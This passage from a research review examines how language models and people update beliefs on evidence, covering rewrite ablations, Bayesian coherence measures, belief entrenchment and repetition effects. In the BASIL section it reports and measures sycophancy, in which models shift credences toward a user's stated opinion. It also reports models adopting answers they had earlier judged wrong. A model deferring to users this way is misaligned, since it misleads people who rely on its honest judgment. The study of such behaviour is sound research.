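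Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One misspelled review starting with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also corrected the spelling without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with "It" again, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from simple comparison and single rewriting moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

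The choice of method also affects results for real reward models. Double rewriting gave much smaller effects of length than simple comparisons, which seem to support critics' claim that these models favour long answers. Much of the supposed bias may come from other features that long answers tend to have.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives unbiased estimates if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if those effects add to the score without interacting with the rest of the text. The first assumption looks doubtful for the drug report. A rewriter that adds "dramatically" when asked for enthusiasm and removes it when asked for plainness changes the evidence differently in each direction, so the error does not cancel. If the rewriter drops the number of patients in the first rewrite, it can't restore the number in the second, so the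 comparison is fair but concerns a vaguer report than the original.

A second rewrite that reverses the first can also test whether the first changed only the intended attribute. If it did, the scores should return to their original values. When Reber and colleagues tried this with sentiment on a set of chatbot answers, the final scores differed from the originals, so the rewriter had altered something else that affected them. Matching scores would be weaker evidence, since the rewriter might have dropped a fact that didn't affect the score.

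### Fifty celebrity stories

The style swap in Lai's study of entertainment news used single rewriting. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote 50 true celebrity stories as sober news, and all four models then judged both versions. DeepSeek-V3.2 called five originals and five rewrites fake. On the rewrites, it corrected three of its earlier errors and made three new ones. GPT-5.2 called 11 originals and 16 rewrites fake, correcting two errors and making seven new ones.

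The lack of a net change for DeepSeek-V3.2 is weak evidence that style doesn't matter. With 50 stories and six changed labels, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, about as large as the gap between celebrity and hard news that Lai wanted to explain. The rise for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. If labels flipped at random, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time.

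A model's labels can change even when the prompt is not rewritten. When Lai reran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 249 true celebrity stories it had called fake, it called 94 of them real, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. These stories were more likely than most to flip because Lai had selected them for being errors, but the result shows why an ablation needs a rerun with the unchanged prompt for comparison. Lai used one when testing a prompt that cast the model as an entertainment-news fact-checker. The new prompt corrected 77 of the 155 stories that DeepSeek-V3.2 still called fake on the rerun. Comparing the new prompt's answers with the original ones would have attributed to the prompt some corrections that a rerun makes anyway.

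Another difficulty is that a language model wrote the sober version of each story and a journalist wrote the celebrity-style version. Lai cites earlier work in which fake-news detectors wrongly flagged true stories after a language model had paraphrased them. GPT-5.2 may have become more suspicious because the text was machine-written rather than because it was sober. Rewriting the sober versions back into celebrity style, as Reber and colleagues' method requires, would help separate these explanations.

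### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, build their scenarios from controlled parts instead of rewriting them freely. In one set of tests, two observers disagree about a fact, such as an object's location. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Zhang and colleagues swap the two track records, change nothing else, and measure how often the model sides with the observer who has the better record. In a separate conversation, they ask the model which observer has been more reliable.

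They tested 13 models on 500 scenarios. The table shows seven of the models on the 300 most tightly matched ones.

| Model | Identified the more reliable observer | Change in choices when the records were exchanged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
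| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All seven models identified the better observer almost perfectly, but some ignored this when choosing and others relied on it completely. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better observer both times, the effect was still 0.7 points, so occasional failures to notice the records don't explain the low scores. This is awkward for accounts of basing that appeal to what a subject considers a good reason or would say in defence of a belief, because a model can recognize that a source is better without that fact affecting its answer.

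Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices, but the records suggest one. Taken at face value, they give odds of 7 to 1 that the better observer's report is right, if nothing else in the scenario favours either side. The change would then be 100 points for a model that always picked the likelier state, and 75 for one that picked each state in proportion to its probability. Grok 4.3, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-6 Sol are therefore all in a reasonable range, while a change near zero means that something else decided the answer. For Qwen3.5-27B, part of the explanation is the order of the reports in the text, which shifted its choices by 43.7 points. GPT-5.4's choices depended much more on whether reports came from separate original records, which also matters when claims are repeated.

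The test measures choices, though, rather than credences. A model whose credence in a state rose from 0.55 to 0.95 would pick that state both times and show no change. Repeating the test with stated probabilities would be useful.

### What the extra text did

Adding text to a prompt also makes the prompt longer and moves the earlier text further from the question. To separate these effects from the effect of the content, Zhang and colleagues used a sham, meaning added text of the same length with no bearing on the question. They gave three Qwen models the original prompt, the prompt with the sham, and three versions with useful additions. The first restated the relevant facts in prose, the second arranged the same facts in a ledger by source and evidence, and the third added a general rule for weighing evidence to the ledger. No version contained new evidence.

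The table gives results for the two larger models over all 500 scenarios, in percentage points.

| Version | Effect of exchanging records: Qwen3.5-27B | Same: Qwen3.6-27B | Effect of text order: Qwen3.5-27B | Same: Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| With sham text | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Facts restated | 25.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
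| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The sham matters most for text order. Restating the facts cut Qwen3.5-27B's sensitivity to order by 35 points, but the sham's irrelevant text alone cut it by 26, so most of the improvement had little to do with the facts. The sham did not make either model use the observers' records, so that effect came from the restated facts. Organizing the facts in a ledger added little, while the rule added 39 points for one model and 47 for the other.

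The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the records in any version, though the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins. All three models answered every question correctly when trusted evidence determined the answer, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed these differences.

The restatement is a counterexample to the simplest form of the causal standard, that only evidence may change a belief. It gave the models no new information, but it moved their choices towards the better source by letting evidence they had already read affect their answers. A sensible causal standard has to permit this kind of change, which can be recognized because the answer becomes more responsive to changes in the evidence. Persuasive style that raises the credence after both good and bad results does not make the answer more responsive.

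### What correlations leave open

Many studies measure which features accompany a change of mind, without removing any of them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and acknowledge any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight models judged whether each reply would do so. Longer replies and those with links did better with both people and models. Replies that used words that weren't in the original post did better with people but worse with models.

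This is useful for comparing people with models, but it doesn't show what persuaded either of them. Length could predict success because readers like long replies, because they respond to the extra arguments and evidence that long replies tend to contain, or because more capable writers write more. Similarly, people who add links may have done more research. Choosing both replies from the same discussion controls for topic but not for writer.

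In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, an early study of models, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) combined correlation with editing. They collected web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, then showed models one passage for each side and recorded how often the models sided with each passage. A passage's readability did not correlate with how often models sided with it, but its similarity to the question did for every model except GPT-4.

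Wan and colleagues then had another language model edit the passages, and compared the results with a trivial edit that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective did not make the passages more convincing, and sometimes made them less so. Adding a prefix that said the text was about the question made them considerably more convincing. Since the prefix leaves the passage itself unchanged, this is good evidence that apparent relevance influenced the models. The result for style is less secure because some of those edits rewrote the whole passage and may have removed evidence, which the trivial edit doesn't control for. The models were also from the GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 generation, so the findings are mainly of historical interest.

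### Taking the facts out of a conversation

Experiments on people provide the most direct test of whether evidence causes belief change. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) found large reductions in people's belief in a conspiracy theory after they talked with an AI that argued against it. This result contradicts a common view, described in the paper, that people hold conspiracy beliefs to meet psychological needs, so facts should have almost no effect. However, the AI was also polite, fluent, patient and apparently neutral, and any of these qualities might have caused the reductions.

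Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed the possible causes of belief change one at a time. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4 and rated it again. The first experiment included 1,290 people.

| What was different about the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 |
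| The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants were told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a conversation on an unrelated topic lowered it by 1.4. A single tailored message lowered it by 11.8, so most of the effect did not require a conversation.

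The comparisons that found no difference could have missed a moderate one. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Disclosing the AI's aim, for example, might have reduced the effect by a few points or not at all. But Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97% that each of these versions kept half or more of the effect.

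The conditions nearly fill a two-by-two table of facts and persuasion, but the group with neither comes from the second experiment and used a different AI, so the comparison is rough. Belief fell by 1.4 points in that group. Compared with that drop, facts alone lowered belief by about 10 points more, persuasion alone by about 2 more, and both together by about 9 or 10 more. Persuasive intent seems to have added nothing to the effect of the facts here, whereas in the invented drug report the style amplified it.

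The ablations did not perfectly isolate single factors. The short replies had half as many words, but they also had a third fewer factual claims (17.7 per conversation compared with 26.2). The AI without facts wrote new replies that used other means of persuasion, rather than the same replies with the facts removed, and it still told participants that their theory was false. Some of the 3.8 points may therefore reflect trust in the AI's word.

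Across three experiments, the effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, but it was still 10.7 points among those whose trust was well below average. A source swap tests the influence of trust more directly by keeping the message and changing its apparent sender. Atwell and colleagues' BASIL does something similar with models by attributing a user's opinion to a third party. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations still reduced these beliefs when participants thought the AI was human.

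Even so, "facts" here means whatever the AI presented as facts. Participants couldn't check most of it during the conversation, and an invented statistic might have changed their beliefs as much as a real one. A change caused by evidence can also be the wrong size. In the first experiment, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6, roughly what a likelihood ratio of 1.8 against the theory would produce. That is a small change for a theory that the evidence clearly contradicts, so these participants may have responded to the evidence but given it too little weight.

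## How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

Researchers have checked language models' updates against Bayes' rule by asking the model for its likelihoods, by setting the likelihoods themselves, and by looking, without likelihoods, for changes in belief that an observer could have predicted. Their results range from nearly perfect updating to updates almost unrelated to the evidence, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measured belief and evidence.

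### Comparing updates with the model's own likelihoods

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which relies entirely on token probabilities. Their example concerns novelists. The model reads "My favourite author is", and the experimenters record the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "Charles Dickens" as the next words. They record them again after adding some evidence, such as the speaker's preference for subtle irony. In a separate run they name the author first and record the probability of the sentence about irony. For two authors A and B and evidence x:

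expected update = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

observed update = log [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] − log [P(A) / P(B)]

Bayes' rule makes the two equal. The coefficient is the correlation between them across 6,460 combinations, each made up of two options, a piece of evidence and an earlier conversation. Using ratios avoids having to list every possible author. It also reduces a known problem, which is that the probability of a string partly reflects how natural its phrasing is, because the same sentence about irony appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

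The table shows some of the results. The slope is how far the model moved for each unit of expected movement.

| Model | Coefficient | Slope | Moved in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3, 10 billion | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 15 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

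Larger models were more coherent, and the trend was strong. Even the best models updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time, although the expected update was sometimes tiny because some of the evidence favoured neither option.

The correlation between expected and actual updates doesn't measure their relative size. A model that always updated half as far as its likelihoods required would still score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues chose correlation anyway because the obvious alternative, the average squared gap between the two updates, favors models that have learned nothing. If a model gives every token the same probability, its expected and actual updates are both zero, so the gap is also zero. The slope does measure relative size, and it was well below 1 in every model.

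Some of that shortfall probably comes from measurement error. The probability of a long sentence is a product over many tokens, so quirks of phrasing add random error to the expected update, which is on the horizontal axis, and this flattens the fitted line. Consistent with this, the slope was lowest for the least probable evidence. If all the scatter came from this error, the true slope would be the fitted slope divided by the square of the correlation, or 0.87 for the Qwen model and 0.84 for the Llama. Even with this generous correction, both models update somewhat less than Bayes' rule requires.

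The models tested were also base models, trained only to predict text, and predicting what a stranger will say about novelists is quite different from judging whether a drug works. The test also uses the model's own likelihoods, so a model that wrongly treats confident prose as evidence could pass it.

### Adding someone's opinion

Atwell and colleagues ask for the numbers in words. Their method, BASIL, asks a model for percentage estimates of the claim X, the evidence E, E if X is true, E if X is false, and X given E. It then calculates what the last answer should have been:

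P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

In the sleeping drug example, P* is 0.56.

The experimenters then used three prompts to ask for the credence in X given E. The first contained no opinion, the second said a named person believed X, and the third replaced that person's name with "I". The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action in a short story was moral, and whether a practice was acceptable in a given country. GPT-5.1 wrote the evidence for the first two topics, and the country was the evidence for the third.

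The first measure is the shift in log-odds, on which 0.69 doubles the odds.

| Model | Shift after a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion was the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

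The last column is better evidence of sycophancy than the total shift, because a stranger's bare opinion carries about as much information as the user's. The user might know a little more about the case, but that hardly justifies tripling the odds, as the smallest model did. GPT-4o-mini mostly gave weight to opinions regardless of who held them.

The second measure is the root-mean-square error between the model's answers and P*. With no opinion in the prompt, this error was between 0.20 and 0.45. Adding the user's opinion changed it by at most 0.06 in either direction, so ordinary updating was a much bigger source of incoherence in these models than sycophancy.

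Those small changes are the net result of larger ones in opposite directions. Suppose P* is 0.56 and a model answers 0.75. If the user's opinion pushes it to 0.85, its error grows from 0.19 to 0.29. A second model, which answers 0.40, might go to 0.55 after the same remark, and its error would fall from 0.16 to 0.01 even if the user knows nothing about the drug. Atwell and colleagues split the cases in which sycophancy occurred by whether the model had already moved too far or too little. The error rose by 0.03 to 0.21 where it had moved too far and fell by 0.09 to 0.36 where it had moved too little. The rise is guaranteed, since a credence that is too high and goes higher must end up further off. But every model showed both rises and falls, so a fall in error is not a sign that a model is using its evidence better.

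A more serious weakness is that P* is the same in all three conditions, which treats the user's opinion as if it carried no evidence, even though Atwell and colleagues hold that a rational agent should treat it as evidence. If a user who has read the full trial says that the drug works, a rise from 0.56 to 0.63 may be reasonable, yet BASIL would count it as added error. The remedy would be to also ask the model how often such a user would hold this opinion if the claim were true, and how often if it were false.

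### Correcting the numbers and training the model

Atwell and colleagues also adjusted the model's credences afterwards. They corrected each starting credence to match how often such claims are true, scaled the odds of the model's final answer by the same factor, and recalculated P* from the corrected starting credence. Together, these changes reduced the average error, but correcting the starting credence alone increased it.

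The method reduces the error without making the updates more Bayesian. It multiplies the odds of the final answer and the odds of P* by the same factor, so their gap in log-odds stays the same (apart from any rounding at 0 and 1). The error shrinks only because that gap spans fewer percentage points near 0 or 1. For example, if the corrected starting credence for the drug is 0.05 instead of 0.30, P* falls from 0.56 to 0.14 and the model's answer falls from 0.75 to 0.27. The error drops from 0.19 to 0.13, but the model still updates as if the likelihood ratio were 7 instead of 3.

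Training can change how a model updates. Atwell and colleagues tried two methods on the smallest Llama that don't require knowing the true answers. For BayesSFT, they selected the 200 cases in each task where the model's answer when no opinion was given came closest to P*, then trained the model to give those answers in all three conditions. For BayesDPO, they showed the model pairs of possible answers and marked the one closer to P* as better.

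| Version of Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Shift after a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion was the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Both methods reduced the error, and both reduced the total shift after the user's opinion, by about a third and two-fifths respectively. But BayesSFT seems to have removed the special treatment of the user largely by making the model defer to everyone. Its benefit also depends on how the experimenters measured the model's belief. When they asked each question five times with some randomness, BayesSFT raised the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO still lowered it, to 0.34. Rewarding a model for giving the same answer with and without the user's opinion may also teach it to ignore users who have relevant knowledge.

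### Predicting the change from the starting point

The martingale property, which requires a reasoner's expected future credence to equal its present one, offers a test that needs no likelihoods at all. *Martingale Score* turns it into a regression over many questions:

change in credence = β₁ × starting credence + β₀ + error

The score is β₁. When it is zero, the starting credence does not predict the change in credence. When it is positive, high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, as happens when reasoning makes a model more confident in what it already believed. The paper calls this belief entrenchment.

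Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, opinions posted on Reddit, and whether a conference would accept a paper. When they reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasting, 0.10 for the Reddit opinions and 0.09 for the papers. These figures cover a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long chain. Telling the models to think critically barely helped. When a model debated a copy of itself about the forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none of the 18 differed reliably from zero.

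In forecasting, predictions tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero, which suggests that the measure detects something harmful. However, the reasoning behind the measure has several gaps.

First, the score uses only the slope. A model that raised every credence by six percentage points, whatever it read, would have a slope of zero and a β₀ of 0.06. It would violate the martingale property on every question and still get a perfect score. Enthusiastic prose could easily produce this pattern, so anyone studying framing should report β₀ too.

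Noise creates a different problem. If an experimenter's reading of the starting credence happens to be too high, the later change will look too low, because she calculates the change by subtracting that reading. With no real relationship between the two, random errors that affect only the first reading produce a slope of

− (variance of the errors) / (variance of the true credences + variance of the errors)

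If true starting credences have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the errors one of 0.10, the errors alone produce a slope of −0.14. A real entrenchment slope of 0.10 would appear as −0.05. Noise of this kind can hide entrenchment but cannot create it, so the 51 positive scores are more convincing. The bias was probably small in this study because a separate judge model read each chain of reasoning and filled in the credences for all its steps at once. An error at one step therefore probably carried over to the next and largely cancelled when one credence was subtracted from the other.

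Miscalibration can create a positive slope, even in a perfect Bayesian. The martingale property holds under the reasoner's own probabilities, but the regression averages over real questions, where the truth may not match those probabilities. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.70 to a group of claims of which 90% are true, and 0.30 to a group of which 10% are true. It then gets a report on each claim from a source that is right 80% of the time, and applies Bayes' rule exactly. Credence in the first group's claims moves to 0.90 after a favourable report and 0.37 after an unfavourable one. Favourable reports are more common than a credence of 0.70 implies, so the group's average rises to 0.76. The second group's average falls to 0.24. The slope is 0.32, higher than any of the averages in the study. If the model had been overconfident instead, the slope would have been negative.

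Underconfidence probably doesn't explain the forecasting results. Answering 0.5 to every question gives an average squared error of 0.25. An underconfident forecaster would do better than that, but the models' errors were close to 0.25. Underconfidence remains a possible explanation for the Reddit results, because those opinions have no agreed answers to check calibration against.

It is also unclear whose credences these are. The judge, usually GPT-4o, had instructions to give its own probability as an independent observer after reading each step, rather than to estimate what the reasoning model believed. A positive score may therefore partly mean that one-sided reasoning persuades its readers. Other judge models and two people gave ratings similar to GPT-4o's, but that agreement does not show whether the ratings match the reasoning model's own credences.

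*From Drift to Coherence* computes a model's exact probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't need a judge. The model answers the same question repeatedly and can see its earlier answers. Because those answers came from its own probabilities, they give it no new evidence. Its probabilities should therefore stay the same on average, but they drifted in the early rounds.

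### How much the starting belief counts

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, separate two things that a single measure of updating runs together, how much weight a model gives to new evidence and how much of its earlier belief survives. In their equation, the log-odds compare an answer that someone has proposed with another possible answer:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + effect of the evidence

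Under Bayes' rule, the prior weight w is 1, which gives a posterior of 0.56 for the sleeping drug. The posterior rises to 0.63 when w is 0.65 and to 0.72 when w is 0.20. When w is zero, which is complete base-rate neglect, it is 0.75.

Their main test used arithmetic problems. They first showed a model only the problem and recorded the probability it gave to various answers. Then they had a user or a software tool propose one of those answers and recorded the probabilities again. Comparing different proposals for the same problem gives w. It was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models that took this test, and between 0.13 and 0.69 across 51 combinations of models and other kinds of problem, so no model gave its earlier belief full weight.

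The weight on the prior, w, also depended on who proposed the answer. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 for users and from 0.00 to 0.44 for tools, and was lower for tools in every model. Gemma-4-E4B had a w of 0.60 for users and zero for tools, so its earlier beliefs about which answer was likelier had no effect once a tool proposed one. Under Bayes' rule, w stays at 1 whatever the source. Greater trust in a source, such as a calculator over a person doing mental arithmetic, should instead increase the effect of the evidence.

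A perfect Bayesian can show a weight below 1 if it expects other sources to make the same mistakes it would make. For example, the answer to 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. A source that gets it wrong might well report 137 but would hardly ever report 5,812. Under Bayes' rule, a report of 137 is therefore weaker evidence for 137 than a report of 5,812 is for 5,812, though 137 has a much higher prior probability. A model that reasons this way should discount the proposals it already finds plausible, which would lower its measured w. But people's mistakes presumably resemble a model's own more than a calculator's faults do, so this explanation predicts a lower weight for users than for tools, and the experiment found the reverse.

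Measurement error could also explain some of the shortfall. Token probabilities change with the preceding text, as Kim and Kang showed, so the probabilities under the bare problem only approximate what the model would have answered just before the proposal. Errors in the starting log-odds flatten the slope here too. But the errors would have to be large to reduce a true weight of 1 to 0.20.

The effect of a proposal depends on how well the model does without it. A slightly wrong proposal cut a model's accuracy to 41% on problems it always solved unaided, but a similar one raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems it almost never solved, perhaps because a nearly correct proposal contains most of the answer.

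### Adopting answers the model has rejected

Kawada and Kellis also asked the models, in separate trials, whether a proposed answer was correct. In one set of problems, the models had to assign "true" or "false" to several variables so that the assignment satisfied a list of conditions. Models that had correctly rejected a proposed assignment still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when they were asked to solve the problem and a source suggested that assignment. On some scientific problems the rate reached 99.4%.

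Trust in the source doesn't justify this, because an assignment that breaks one condition is wrong however reliable its source is. The models could detect such errors when asked to check. They probably either don't check unless the task calls for it or don't act on the result. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' models identified the more reliable observer but didn't use that information when choosing whom to believe.

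A test that elicits likelihoods in separate prompts can therefore misrepresent what the model used in its update. When prompted, a model might give a high probability that a useless drug gets an enthusiastic write-up, but then fail to use that probability when updating on such a write-up. BASIL would correctly register an error, but the error would come from leaving out the likelihoods rather than from multiplying them incorrectly.

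### Why another study found nearly Bayesian updating

In March 2026, six months before Kawada and Kellis's results, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *The α-Law of Observable Belief Revision in Large Language Model Inference*, reported that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 revise their beliefs almost as Bayes' rule requires. The models gave probabilities for the possible answers to graduate-level and other test questions, saw the results of a check on those answers, and gave probabilities again. The researchers fitted

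log (probability after) = α × [log (probability before) + log (evidence)] + constant

Bayes' rule corresponds to an α of 1, and the average was 1.16.

This may be compatible with prior weights of 0.20 to 0.65, because the equation gives the starting belief and the evidence the same exponent. If a model starts out undecided between the options, its starting belief has almost no influence on the fit. At even odds, the starting log-odds are zero whatever weight they are given, so a model that ignored its starting belief completely could still score 1. When Farmer and colleagues tried to estimate separate weights for the starting belief and the evidence, they found the two hard to tell apart if the starting probabilities were nearly equal. Kawada and Kellis avoided this problem by comparing proposals that the model had initially found more and less likely.

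Another difference is the strength of the evidence, which Farmer and colleagues assigned themselves. For multiple-choice questions, they coded the check as 0.9 for the correct answer and split the remaining 0.1 among the others. Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for four options, then raises the answer that passed the check to 0.94. With the check coded as 0.9, α is about 1.16, a slight overreaction. If they had coded it as 0.95, the same change in the model's probabilities would have given an α of 0.95, a slight underreaction. In a later version of the paper, they stress that no single value of α describes all settings, partly because it changes with the coding.

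The two studies also differ in that Farmer and colleagues relied mainly on stated probabilities from commercial models, while Kawada and Kellis relied mainly on token probabilities from open ones. In a small comparison on 30 questions, GPT-5.2's α was about 1.06 when calculated from its stated probabilities and 0.80 when calculated from its token probabilities. Because the coded evidence always favoured the correct answer, we can infer little from the near-Bayesian result about how models handle misleading evidence.

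Both findings can be right, because models can respond to a clear verdict by a roughly sensible amount and still give too little weight to their priors. In the drug example, underweighting the prior would push the answer from 0.56 towards 0.75, as persuasive prose might. An experimenter who wants to attribute the shift to persuasive prose first needs to measure how much weight the model gives its prior when the prose is plain.

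### Many pieces of evidence in a row

Underweighting the starting belief has a larger effect as a conversation goes on. If a model multiplies its current log-odds by w with each message, three messages multiply the original log-odds by w³, which is one eighth when w is 0.5. Earlier messages lose weight in the same way, so the order of the evidence affects the final belief, whereas a Bayesian with independent sources would reach the same belief in any order. Kawada and Kellis found order effects of the kind this predicts when two messages arrived in sequence.

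Farmer and colleagues found a related decline in GPT-4, whose α fell from 0.84 to 0.54 over seven rounds of feedback from a simulated checker. Later rounds therefore changed its beliefs less than Bayes' rule would require. They present this as a benefit, because an α below 1 keeps errors from growing through repeated revision, but strong evidence that arrives late may also get too little weight.

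Most benchmarks would miss such a decline because they score only the final answer. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole path of a model's beliefs with that of a Bayesian reasoner, using three simulated tasks of increasing complexity in which evidence arrives over many turns. The path matters because a model that overreacts early and underreacts later can end on the right number even if every update was wrong.

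*AGM-Bench* tests repeated revision without probabilities. It uses the AGM theory, named after the logicians Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in which a reasoner either accepts a statement or doesn't. The benchmark turns six of the theory's rules, or postulates, into 2,400 artificial scenarios:

| Postulate | What it requires after new information |
|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new information |
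| Consistency | Don't end up with contradictory beliefs |
| Inclusion | Add nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new information |
| Vacuity | If the new information contradicts nothing, simply add it |
| Extensionality | Respond in the same way to logically equivalent statements |
| Preservation | Keep beliefs that the new information doesn't affect |

Extensionality is the invariance principle in another form. The benchmark also includes the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, which govern several revisions in a row.

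All seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically broke Inclusion and Preservation. Over several revisions, they tended to keep withdrawn statements and drop others that should have survived. For example, a model that learns that the sleeping drug's trial was fraudulent should give up the trial's result but keep its belief about who makes the drug. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions, but their performance declined faster as revisions accumulated.

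The high score for Success is weak evidence that the models reason well, because the postulate requires a reasoner to accept whatever it is told. A model that believes every rumour would satisfy it. That rule is reasonable in a logic puzzle, where the new information is true by stipulation, but poor for reports that might be wrong. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can adjust its beliefs to fit new information, but not whether it was right to accept that information.

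*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* reports the worst updating in these studies. It collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in a card game where the players' strategies carry information about their hands. The model gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large and had a correlation of about 0.06 with the correct updates. The model seems to have changed its beliefs by nearly the same amount whether the evidence was strong or weak.

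That correlation is far below the 0.48 to 0.74 in the table of coherence coefficients, but the coefficient compares a model with its own likelihoods, while the card game compares it with the true ones. The model could find the true likelihoods only by working out how the players' strategies affect what they do, so it could be fully coherent and still do badly at the game.

The most recent assessment, by Filbry and colleagues in October 2026, is also the most favourable. They examined whether models' probabilities were coherent and whether the models could reach a correct answer calculated by someone else. They concluded that current models with suitable tools could already carry out complex belief updates in scientific discovery. This fits the other results better than it may seem to, because once a model has a starting credence and two likelihoods, a tool can multiply them without omitting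 the starting credence or rounding the likelihoods. But the tool cannot detect whether the model chose a likelihood ratio of 7 because the trial was good or because the report was well written.

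## When repetition should change a belief

A tool that multiplies likelihood ratios also needs a way to determine how many to multiply. If three newspapers report the sleeping drug's trial, a model that applies a ratio of 3 for each report will move its belief from 0.30 to 0.92, while one that counts the trial once will move only to 0.56. The right number depends on source dependence, the degree to which reports share an origin and so can share its errors. People and many language models often overlook it, though a few recent models handle it almost perfectly when the prompt explains how the reports arose.

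### Why repeated claims seem truer to people

Repeating a claim can make people believe it more, even when no source is given. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had college students rate their confidence in the truth of 60 plausible statements about subjects such as politics and sport, in each of three sessions held two weeks apart. Few students would have known whether the statements were true. Some statements appeared in every session, and ratings of those rose whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

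Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, call this illusory truth effect very robust, citing a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. They also cite several studies in which the effect occurred even though people knew whether the statements were true.

It is less clear how repetition affects belief when a person already knows the answer. In 2015 Fazio and colleagues compared two explanations. In the first, a person searches her memory and relies on familiarity only if she finds no answer. In the second, familiarity sometimes leads her to answer "true" before she searches. Suppose she knows 60% of the answers and guesses "true" or "false" equally often on the rest. Once a statement is familiar, she relies on familiarity 20% of the time that she gets the chance.

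| Statements | True ones she calls "true" | False ones she calls "true" |
|---|---|---|
| New | 80% | 20% |
| Repeated, if she searches memory first | 84% | 24% |
| Repeated, if familiarity comes first | 84% | 36% |

With these figures, the explanations differ only about false statements. Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the second explanation but not the first. Schmidt and Heck tested both again in three experiments, varying the share of statements that were true. Their results also suggest that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. But they could not rule out the memory-first explanation if people know different amounts about true and false statements.

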